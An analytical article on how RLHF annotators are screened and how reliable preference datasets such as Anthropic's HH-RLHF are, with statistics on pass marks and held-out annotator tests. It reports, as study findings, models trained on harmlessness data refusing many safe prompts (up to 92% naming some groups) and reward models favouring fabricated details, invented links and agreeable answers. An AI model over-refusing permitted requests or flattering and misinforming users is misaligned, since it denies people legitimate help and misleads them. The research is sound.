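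High agreement on categories shows that annotators can apply the researchers' rule, not that they think it is right, because the researchers have already decided the debatable questions. Ji and colleagues also don't report whether they counted agreement by category or by the final label. If an answer falls into only one of the 14 categories, an annotator who ticks none of them matches the researchers on 13 of 14, or 93%, but gets the overall label wrong. If agreement was counted by category, much of a 90% score could come from the many boxes that nobody would tick.

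### The tests for Llama 2 and GopherCite

Meta used marks between those of InstructGPT and BeaverTails. Its paper on an openly released family of chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes four tests for annotators:

| What candidates did | What they needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Timed grammar, reading and writing exercises, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the opening part, then an average of 4 on the others |
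| 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team's preferences on more than 26 |
| Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

The 31-question test required at least 27 matches, or 87%, which is a high level of agreement for preferences. Meta first collected answers from several team members, so it could have found and removed questions on which they disagreed. The paper does not explain how the team combined their answers.

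It is also unclear which annotators took these tests. Meta says it used them to choose annotators for its various data collection tasks, and two of the tests included ranking. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose about their training data, links the tests to annotators who wrote example answers, and concludes that nobody outside Meta can tell whether preference annotators took them too.

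DeepMind's procedure for GopherCite is clearer. GopherCite answers a question and supports its answer with a quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) used annotators in the UK, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, who all had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. They judged whether each of two answers was plausible and supported by its quotation, then chose between them.

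To join the pool of "super raters", a candidate had to agree with the researchers 85% of the time on plausibility, support and preference, excluding ties. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons, and 24 of them passed. After three more rounds, the pool had 113 members, who supplied all the training data.

DeepMind gave an easier check to everyone who joined a new experiment, including people outside the pool. They answered four simple examples and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each, so the check also trained them. The researchers discarded data from anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% passed. This check removed people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, whereas the super-rater test selected those who judged most like the researchers.

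### How much luck there is in a pass mark

Whether 24 passes out of 100 is a sign of careful selection depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose a candidate would agree with the gold labels on a share *a* of an unlimited supply of similar items. Call this the candidate's true agreement. On a test of *n* independent items, the chance of getting at least *m* matches is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

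Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items match. The table gives the chance of passing for two test lengths and two pass marks.

| True agreement | 20 items, 75% mark | 20 items, 85% mark | 100 items, 75% mark | 100 items, 85% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 25% | 4% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 77% | 70% | 29% | 73% | 3% |
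| 85% | 93% | 65% | over 99% | 57% |

Even a 20-item test excludes nearly everyone who guesses, but it is much worse at separating mediocre annotators from good ones. With a 75% pass mark, a quarter of annotators whose true accuracy is 65% pass, and three in ten of those whose true accuracy is 77% fail.

According to the table, about 29 of GopherCite's 100 candidates would have reached 85% on 20 comparisons even if all of them had the same true agreement of 77% on preferences. In fact 24 passed, and they also had to pass on plausibility and support. The candidates surely differed in ability, but the pass rate alone doesn't show it. The researchers could have checked by giving the 24 a new set of comparisons. If their average fell to that of the whole group, the first test had mostly selected people who got lucky.

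A longer test helps most when good candidates are rare. Suppose one candidate in five has a true rate of agreement with researchers of 77%, and the rest have a rate of 65%. With a pass mark of 75%, about 42% of those who pass a 20-item test belong to the better group, compared with about 90% of those who pass a 100-item test.

A longer test helps far less with people close to the mark. Going from 20 items to 100 raises the pass rate of someone at 77% only from 70% to 73%. The typical error in a test score is √(a(1 − a)/n), which for this candidate falls from 9.4 percentage points to 4.2, still twice the distance to the mark. The developer would need about 1,200 items for such a person to pass 95% of the time. Lowering the mark takes far fewer items. With a mark of 70% on 100 items, about 96% of people at 77% pass, but so do 17% of those at 65%.

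Which error matters more depends on the supply of annotators. A developer using a large crowdsourcing platform can set a strict pass mark, turn away many good candidates and still fill the pool. If the work needs scarce specialists, a strict mark could leave the developer short of annotators, and OpenAI's 2020 experiments suggest that the gain from filtering may be small.

Requiring candidates to pass several tests excludes more of them than any single pass mark suggests. A candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41% chance of passing all four. Scores on related tests are not fully independent, so fewer candidates are excluded in practice, but the effect is still a good reason for soft cutoffs like OpenAI's, which allow a strong result on one test to make up for an unlucky one on another.

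The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Three rankings of nine outputs contain 108 pairs, but a candidate who misunderstands one prompt may get many of its 36 pairs wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so closely related that their reward model overfitted when they trained it on them as separate examples. A test with many prompts and a few outputs for each gives a developer more information than one with the same number of pairs from a few long rankings.

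Mistakes in the gold labels can make a good candidate fail. If the researchers have mislabelled four of 20 items, a candidate who judges every item correctly scores 80% and fails an 85% mark. If each gold label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, that candidate would fail about 13% of 20-item tests and 4% of 100-item tests. A longer test does not help if the researchers' mistakes are consistent, because it then more reliably selects candidates who make the same mistakes.

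Even with perfect labels, a pass mark close to the researchers' own level of agreement would exclude many of them. Someone who agreed with a colleague 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's 2020 project, would have a 54% chance of passing a 20-item test graded by that colleague if the pass mark were 75%, and a 17% chance if it were 85%. Before setting a pass mark, a developer could have several researchers take the test and see how many pass.

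### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Published details of current entry tests are scarce. *Decoding Alignment* found nothing about annotator selection in Meta's work after Llama 2. Much of the recent information comes from journalists, who describe hiring through intermediaries and a growing demand for specialists. In September 2025, for example, xAI laid off at least 500 generalist annotators ahead of a planned tenfold increase in specialists, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Hiring for subject knowledge differs from hiring for agreement with researchers, who may know less about the subject than the candidates do.

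凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes how a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, applied to Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers. An AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work, subject to a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

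Her first project, which involved writing prompts, model answers and grading criteria, ended within days. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her account doesn't mention a test of whether she judged conversations as the client would. It covers only one person, and other projects may well use such tests. An interview about a résumé can show whether someone has relevant experience, but it can't replace such a test because it doesn't show how that person would choose between two outputs.

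Passing a test doesn't guarantee effort afterwards either. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Several contractors had been fired for using AI to do the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid this and that it removes people immediately once it confirms a case. Another annotator, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

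These two habits would affect training differently. Suppose each of 100 annotators can agree with the researchers 85% of the time. If ten of them choose at random, the pool's agreement falls to about 82%, and the reward model can average out most of the noise. If ten deliberately reverse their choices, agreement falls to 78%, and their comparisons cancel out those of ten honest colleagues. The annotator who told Cox about picking the worst answers wasn't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. A small effect is plausible for one person, but less so when most comparisons have only one judge and many annotators behave the same way.

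The contractors who review others' work on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, they are not allowed to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell suspected annotators what raised suspicion, because that would make cheating easier to hide. One drawback for calibration is that a wrongly suspected annotator does not learn what looked wrong.

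## Anthropic's 2022 assistant data, collected without an agreement test

Anthropic collected one of the most widely used sets of preference data without first testing its annotators' judgment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how people chatted with the company's language models and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic selected these annotators by how well they wrote, and only later checked how often they agreed with its researchers. The agreement rate was about 63%, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Anthropic published the data, usually called HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), so other researchers can audit it.

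### Selecting annotators by their writing

The annotators wrote the prompts and judged the responses. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for help with any text-only task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which moved the conversation further towards harm. Training then treated the less harmful response as the preferred one. Anthropic wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmful", so it mostly let annotators interpret both words themselves.

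Anthropic started with US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk who had the platform's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated only this group. They looked at how sophisticated and varied each person's conversations were, and chose "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project. They also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting, and banned a few annotators whose data was very poor. The select group eventually grew to about 30 people, about half from each platform. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mainly on the harmlessness data.

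Bai and colleagues chose this approach because they conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses better, and because writing was easier to check than labels. They also hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their data as useful, for the effort, as a smaller dataset with more checking.

About 20 people supplied most of the comparisons, so the crowd was smaller than the word suggests. Each comparison arose in one person's conversation, and normally only that person judged it. Therefore, only the reward model could average different people's views, and it could do so only across similar comparisons.

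If annotators match a standard 77% of the time, their choices lean 27 points away from an even split, compared with 13 points if they match it 63% of the time. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so showing the weaker lean as clearly takes roughly (27/13)² = 4.3 times as many comparisons. Collecting the extra data may well be worthwhile if unchecked comparisons are cheap, but this estimate assumes that annotators' errors are random and not shared.

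Researcher gold labels would also have been awkward to use here. Researchers on a summarization project can send everyone the same posts, but these annotators made up their own conversations. Anthropic tried having them review each other's choices, but those who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the better response was harder to pick. A strict agreement test might have removed some of the most useful annotators or led them to ask easier questions. Anthropic was also updating its models frequently, so the difficulty of the comparisons kept changing.

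The researchers then considered scoring annotators by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these scores poorly matched the researchers' own spot-checks of the annotators' writing. The mismatch is only weak evidence against the conjecture that good writers are good judges, because the review scores were noisy. Checking the writing still made sense for the half of the job that involved writing prompts, since the prompts became part of the training data.

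Selecting annotators by their writing also depended on the researchers' taste. The researchers judged by intuition which conversations were sophisticated, so they favoured people whose writing they found interesting. Unlike OpenAI's method, Anthropic's did not require annotators to share the researchers' view of which response was better.

Anthropic did give annotators some guidance. It was in touch with the select group daily on Slack, where it discussed difficult cases, and the helpfulness task linked to detailed instructions with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the model quotes a price of $317. The instructions call this a terrible response because the model had no access to flight prices. This guidance was a form of onboarding, but annotators received no score or individual feedback on how far their choices differed from the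 researchers'.

### What the 63% figure measures

The figure comes from about 320 comparisons in the test data. A sample that size has a standard error of a little under three percentage points, so chance can't explain the whole gap with OpenAI. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

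The agreement figures cover the researchers, the annotators and the reward model as groups, with no rates for individual annotators. An average of 63% could mean that nearly every annotator was close to 63%, or that some reached 75% while others were guessing. Individual rates would also have shown whether the better writers agreed more with the researchers, as the selection method assumed.

The rate at which the researchers agreed with each other is also missing, and without it the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators doesn't establish how accurate the annotators were. If errors were independent and the researchers also agreed with each other 63% of the time, both groups would be right on about three-quarters of comparisons. If the researchers instead agreed with each other 80% of the time, they would be right on about 89% of comparisons and the annotators on only 67%.

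The table compares the figure with those from projects that did test annotators.

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Annotator and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators | 73% | 0.45 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | Two annotators | 62% | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Annotator and researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

Corrected for chance, Anthropic's annotators agreed with researchers about half as much as OpenAI's did. The missing entry test may not explain the gap. BeaverTails's annotators had matched the researchers on at least 90% of an entry test, yet they agreed with one another about helpfulness no more than Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers. The BeaverTails and Anthropic figures measure agreement between different people, but they suggest that judging answers to open-ended questions is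 harder than judging summaries.

One difficulty is that the annotator and the researcher don't have the same information. When two people compare summaries, both can read the original post. In Anthropic's project, the annotator had asked the question and knew what kind of help would be useful, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. If someone asks what to do on a free afternoon, and one response suggests shopping and the other the zoo, the person who asked is arguably the better judge.

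The two companies also treated ties differently. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly annotators preferred a response, and the company dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences, which should have raised agreement by removing some close cases. But OpenAI left out comparisons on which either the annotator or the researcher had no preference, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its researchers could decline to choose. If they had to pick a response, some of their choices were nearly random.

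Finally, agreement depends on how similar the outputs are. Anthropic's annotators mostly compared responses from models of the same size, and the choice became harder as those models improved. The company's final reward model predicted 74% of annotators' choices between responses from the first model, 70% between responses picked as the best of several samples, and 67% between responses from models trained with reinforcement learning. Agreement in OpenAI's project also varied from one pair of summaries to another. OpenAI also gave its annotators much more feedback after they had passed the test. Screening may account for part of the 14-point gap, but no experiment has measured how much.

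### What the reward model learned, and what annotators missed

Despite the low agreement, the reward model did well on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had built earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. These comparisons are probably clearer than ordinary conversations, so the 86% isn't directly comparable to the 63%. Still, the result suggests that much of the annotators' disagreement with researchers was noise, which the reward model averaged out. On the 320 ordinary comparisons, the largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, though it had learned from annotators' choices.

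The reward model's worst mistakes on the separate set were all failures of honesty. In one item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The intended answer admits ignorance and suggests searching online. The alternative is a confident explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and says a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. Anthropic's researchers wrote the explanation, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data, but annotators will favor this kind of answer if they reward detail and don't check facts.

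The annotators often didn't check web links, although an invented link is one of the easiest falsehoods to expose. Bai and colleagues report that annotators frequently preferred responses with links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", and the detailed instructions warned that the model often made up websites. Many annotators therefore weren't applying a rule they had been given, which was a separate problem from their own sense of helpfulness. An agreement test that included a few dead links could have revealed this early, provided the researchers had clicked on the links when they wrote the gold labels.

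Annotators also slightly favoured responses that agreed with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable each response was in 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. Some of this gap is appropriate, since users are often right. The gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. But it was 14.7 points for contested moral claims, about the same as for valid factual ones. A reward model may learn a general link between agreement and reward from all these cases together.

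The size of this lean depends on the annotators and how they judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of just 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators in five countries chose among four responses. Its prompts, models and annotators all differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Anthropic's selection method.

### How many of the labels are wrong

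HH-RLHF is still in regular use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. Estimates of its share of wrong labels range from a few percent to nearly 40%, mainly because the auditors used different standards. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct, so it judges each method by the models trained on the cleaned data.

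The most detailed audit, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), checked the annotators' choices against a committee of eight other reward models with high scores on a public leaderboard. Each model scored both responses in a comparison, and the researchers counted how many models gave the higher score to the response Anthropic's annotator had preferred.

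| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The claim that more than a quarter of the labels are unreliable is based on the first two rows combined. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 40 comparisons from each row and let them also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The more committee members agreed with the original label, the more often these people did too, which is evidence that the committee's votes are informative.

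The clearest errors were in the first row. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the preferred response suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while the rejected one recommended a dog bed and toys. In this row, 64% of the comparisons where most of the three people also rejected the original label were plain mistakes like this. These made up at most about 4.5% of the whole dataset, though other rows must contain some mistakes too. Most of the remaining disagreement had other causes, such as personal taste or whether an assistant should answer at once or ask for details first.

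The committee is therefore a reasonable way to find labels to recheck, especially where all eight models disagree with the annotator, but it is a poor standard for judging the rest. Developers often train such models on datasets like UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, so the committee partly measures how far Anthropic's annotators differed from an AI's ratings. Eight models with similar training data may also share mistakes, as may eight annotators with the same instructions. A reward model that can't open web links is no better than a careless annotator at noticing dead ones. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the committee's judgments may differ from people's actual preferences.

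They also tested the committee's judgments by using them to clean the training data. They reversed the labels that all eight models disagreed with, and removed harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three models agreed with the label. A model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original on 77 of 100 prompts. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and another reward model supplied the other scores. Because AI models had also corrected the labels, AI judges would be expected to favor the model trained on the cleaned data, whether or not human users would notice an improvement.

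*RLTHF* (2025) offers a more even comparison with OpenAI's data because it applies one method to both datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset's labels, and the finished model contradicted 25% of those labels for HH-RLHF and 20% for OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 and 0.60, a much smaller difference than the one between 0.26 and 0.54. By this measure, OpenAI's screening and feedback were associated with only slightly more consistent labels, although the method can't detect shared biases.

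The highest estimate is the least convincing. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector on several datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response on a scale. The detector apparently treated each HH-RLHF response as a separate item with its own label, since Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons Anthropic collected. But a bad response can be correctly labelled "preferred" if the other one was worse, and a detector that assesses it alone may well flag it.

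### Preferred responses that were still harmful

Such cases are common in the harmlessness data. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 responses that counted as the less harmful of their pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to give a useful answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. The exact shares are uncertain because only one person judged each response. But the three people in Yeh and colleagues' audit also often marked both responses in this part of the data as bad.

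An agreement test would have done little to keep harmful responses from being recorded as preferred. An annotator who correctly picks the worse of two harmful responses agrees with the researchers, but the other response, also harmful, becomes the preferred one. The causes were the weak models of the time and the decision to steer conversations towards harm. Anthropic recognized the problem with this steering. Its reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of good replies to harmful requests, and the company recommended that others have annotators choose the better response instead.

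The prompts also covered an odd range of subjects because Anthropic left "harmful" undefined. Some annotators asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. Many mentioned particular groups of people, and terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness ones. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the full dataset and found that they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe requests, up from almost none after training on the helpfulness data alone. The models trained on the full dataset also refused 16% to 34% of safe requests. One of them refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American", but 20% of those containing "older". When the researchers removed every comparison whose prompt named such a group, refusals of safe prompts fell in two of the three models.

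Yeh and colleagues recommend giving annotators a "both are bad" option to keep poor pairs out of future datasets. Anthropic had already done something similar for the helpfulness data. It asked annotators to choose a button near the middle of the scale when both responses had serious problems, and it discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences. This may be one reason the committee found fewer doubtful labels in that data.

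## Testing reward models on annotators who did not supply the training data

A developer can check whether a reward model has learned only its annotators' taste by testing how well it predicts the choices of held-out annotators, people whose judgments were never used to train it. The model should be about equally accurate for both groups if it learned something most people share, but clearly more accurate for the training annotators if it learned only the habits of that selected group.

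A reward model averages out individual annotators' quirks but not a preference that most of them share, so its accuracy on held-out annotators depends on who they are. Screening for agreement with researchers could create such a shared preference. New people who passed the same test would probably have it too, so the model would predict their judgments well.

### InstructGPT's two experiments

OpenAI ran one experiment with unscreened outsiders and another within its screened team.

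OpenAI hired a separate group of annotators through Upwork and Scale AI who took no screening test and produced no training data. They judged outputs from InstructGPT, GPT-3 and other models, and ranked the models much as the training annotators did. Ouyang and colleagues report that both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, and conclude that their models had not simply overfitted to the training annotators.

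The result shows that annotators OpenAI had not screened could see the improvement too. But a similar win rate is weak evidence that they agreed with the screened annotators on individual comparisons, because opposite disagreements cancel out. The screened annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 about 85% of the time. If, in every 100 comparisons, the unscreened annotators reversed all 15 of InstructGPT's losses and 15 of its 85 wins, the two groups would disagree on 30 comparisons, but InstructGPT would still win 85.

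Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that two groups of annotators can disagree on individual comparisons and still produce the same ranking of models. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between outputs of six models. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, but their judgments ranked the six models in the same order. On MT-Bench, MT-Bench's authors and recruited experts judged the same items. These two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases, and their rankings also matched.

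The order held partly by luck. On MultiPref, only one gap between neighbouring models was large, and the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that a change of annotators would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six, and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten. GPT-3 and InstructGPT were very far apart, so OpenAI's ranking was likely to hold with different annotators. A reward model, however, learns from each comparison separately, not from the overall ranking.

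In OpenAI's other experiment, the researchers divided the project's annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested these on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, against 72.4 ± 0.4% for annotators in the training set. The 2.8-point drop is small but exceeds the margins of error, so the models apparently learned a little that was specific to the people they were trained on. The paper does not say whether the 72.4% comes from comparisons the models had already seen. If it does, memorization would account for some of the drop.

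All five groups belonged to the same team, so this experiment does not measure the effect of selecting that team. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on the unscreened group, which would be needed to measure it.

Even that figure would have been a fairly weak test, since nobody knows how many of the unscreened annotators would have passed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured annotators' consistency in a dataset of harm ratings by how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. It found that consistency varied continuously, with no gap between good annotators and bad ones. If agreement with researchers varies in the same way, a pass mark divides people who are mostly alike, and an unscreened group will overlap heavily with a screened one. Using candidates who failed the screening test would give a clearer comparison.

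### How accurate a reward model could be

A reward model can predict annotators better than they predict each other, as in Richie and colleagues' simulation. An accuracy of 72.4% is therefore not necessarily the most a reward model could achieve, even though the training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, the two-rater formula implies that each matches their shared standard about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A model that always matched the standard would then match a single annotator's choice about 84% of the time, which is more often than two annotators agree, because both annotators make mistakes.

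The 84% assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, but a range is possible without that assumption. For any one comparison, let q be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular output. Then:

two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)²

the best possible model matches one annotator with probability q

The best possible accuracy is never lower than the average agreement between annotators. If average agreement is 72.6%, the best possible accuracy is between 72.6% and 84%, and it is 72.6% only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. OpenAI's reward models scored at or slightly below 72.6%, so they probably had room to improve, even on the annotators who supplied their training data.

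### Why the unscreened annotators agreed more

The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened ones. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. The difference is too large to be random variation, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if screening made judgments more consistent.

The simplest explanation is that the unscreened group had easier comparisons. Since these annotators produced no training data, they presumably worked on evaluations, which often compare a strong model with a weak one. The training comparisons were mostly between outputs of similar models. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the summaries, so a five-point gap would not be surprising. Changes in the instructions could also have contributed,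 because the training annotators worked under several versions.

Screening may also have lowered agreement among annotators. OpenAI wanted a team whose members knew about different topics and cultural groups, and such people may notice different faults in the same output. Or the unscreened annotators may have agreed with one another more because they relied on an obvious cue such as length. The paper doesn't report how often the unscreened annotators agreed with the researchers, which would help decide between these explanations.

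A reward model's accuracy on annotators who supplied its training data is hard to compare with its accuracy on those who did not, because a more consistent group is easier to predict. Under the two-rater formula, a reward model that scores 72.4% on the screened group matches that group's shared standard about 83% of the time. If it matched the unscreened group's standard equally well, it would score about 75% on them, because they agree with each other more often. A score of 72% on both groups would therefore look like perfect generalization despite a loss of about three points. Developers should report each group's internal agreement next to the reward model's accuracy on that group.

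*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) trained models on three datasets to predict which of two jokes people preferred, then tested each model on all three. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on ScaleAI | Tested on H.Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| ScaleAI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| H.Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit preferences was the best at predicting them but nearly useless on the other datasets. The model trained on ScaleAI data did better on both of the other datasets than on its own, presumably because the ScaleAI preferences were noisier or the jokes closer in quality. Judged alone, that model would appear to generalize perfectly. The datasets differ in both jokes and audiences, so the table doesn't show how much of the Reddit model's drop in performance was due to differences in taste.

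### When a model learns to recognize its annotators

Averaging removes individual quirks only if the model can't identify who wrote each example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that models often can. They trained BERT, a language model, on each of three datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences.

BERT's accuracy rose on all three datasets when its input included who had written each example. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also identify many of the most productive writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for recognizing the top five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

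The researchers then tested BERT on writers whose examples were not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for groups of five such writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other datasets, accuracy fell for roughly half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 points on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples.

To check whether new writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's held-out examples into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the writer's absence from the training data had caused much of the difficulty. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. They recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training set and the test set.

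A reward model is less likely to learn to recognize individual annotators when they only choose between outputs, because a choice reveals far less of a person's style than a written question. About 80% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training set came from customers, so the set contained little text that could identify an annotator. The risk is greater in Anthropic's 2022 data, because annotators wrote their own prompts and about 20 of them supplied most of the comparisons. A reward model could learn to associate certain subjects and writing styles with a particular annotator's preferences. This would raise its accuracy on a random test split, because the same annotators would appear in both the training and test data.

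### Tests on new people and other countries

Recent tests mostly use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses. PRISM identifies each participant, so researchers can exclude all of a person's data from training. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons from 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. It predicted their preferences 64.0% of the time.

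The 64% for PRISM is lower than the 69.6% for InstructGPT's held-out groups, but the two are hard to compare. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects. No two of them judged the same comparison, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate or tell how close 64% is to the best possible result.

Some of the errors surely come from people's inconsistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of cases. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a held-out test needs repeated judgments to separate people with different tastes from people who are inconsistent.

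In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tested an existing reward model on PRISM participants from seven countries. They then trained it further on data from other participants from the same country and retested it on the same held-out people.

| Country | Existing reward model | After training on the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
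| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The existing model was barely better than guessing for Mexican participants, which an overall average would have hidden. Some of the gains from extra training came from the model becoming familiar with PRISM's kind of conversation rather than from learning national taste, and it might have improved as much with the same amount of data from another country. The figures for single countries are also uncertain because only about 15% of each country's participants were in the test set.

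PRISM is itself a limited sample of the world's population. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of PRISM's participants are white, and over 40% come from the United States or Britain.

A model's outputs can depend on whose ratings it was trained on. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The models' scores for toxicity or emotional awareness differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on which groups were compared.

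But people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning also disagreed about toxicity, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44. Raj similarly found that demographics explained little about how individual PRISM participants used the rating scale. The only clear effect was gender, which accounted for about 2% of the variation in how generously people scored. A held-out group with the same demographics as the training group may therefore still judge differently, and testing on a mixed group may miss a disagreement that matters to one part of the population.

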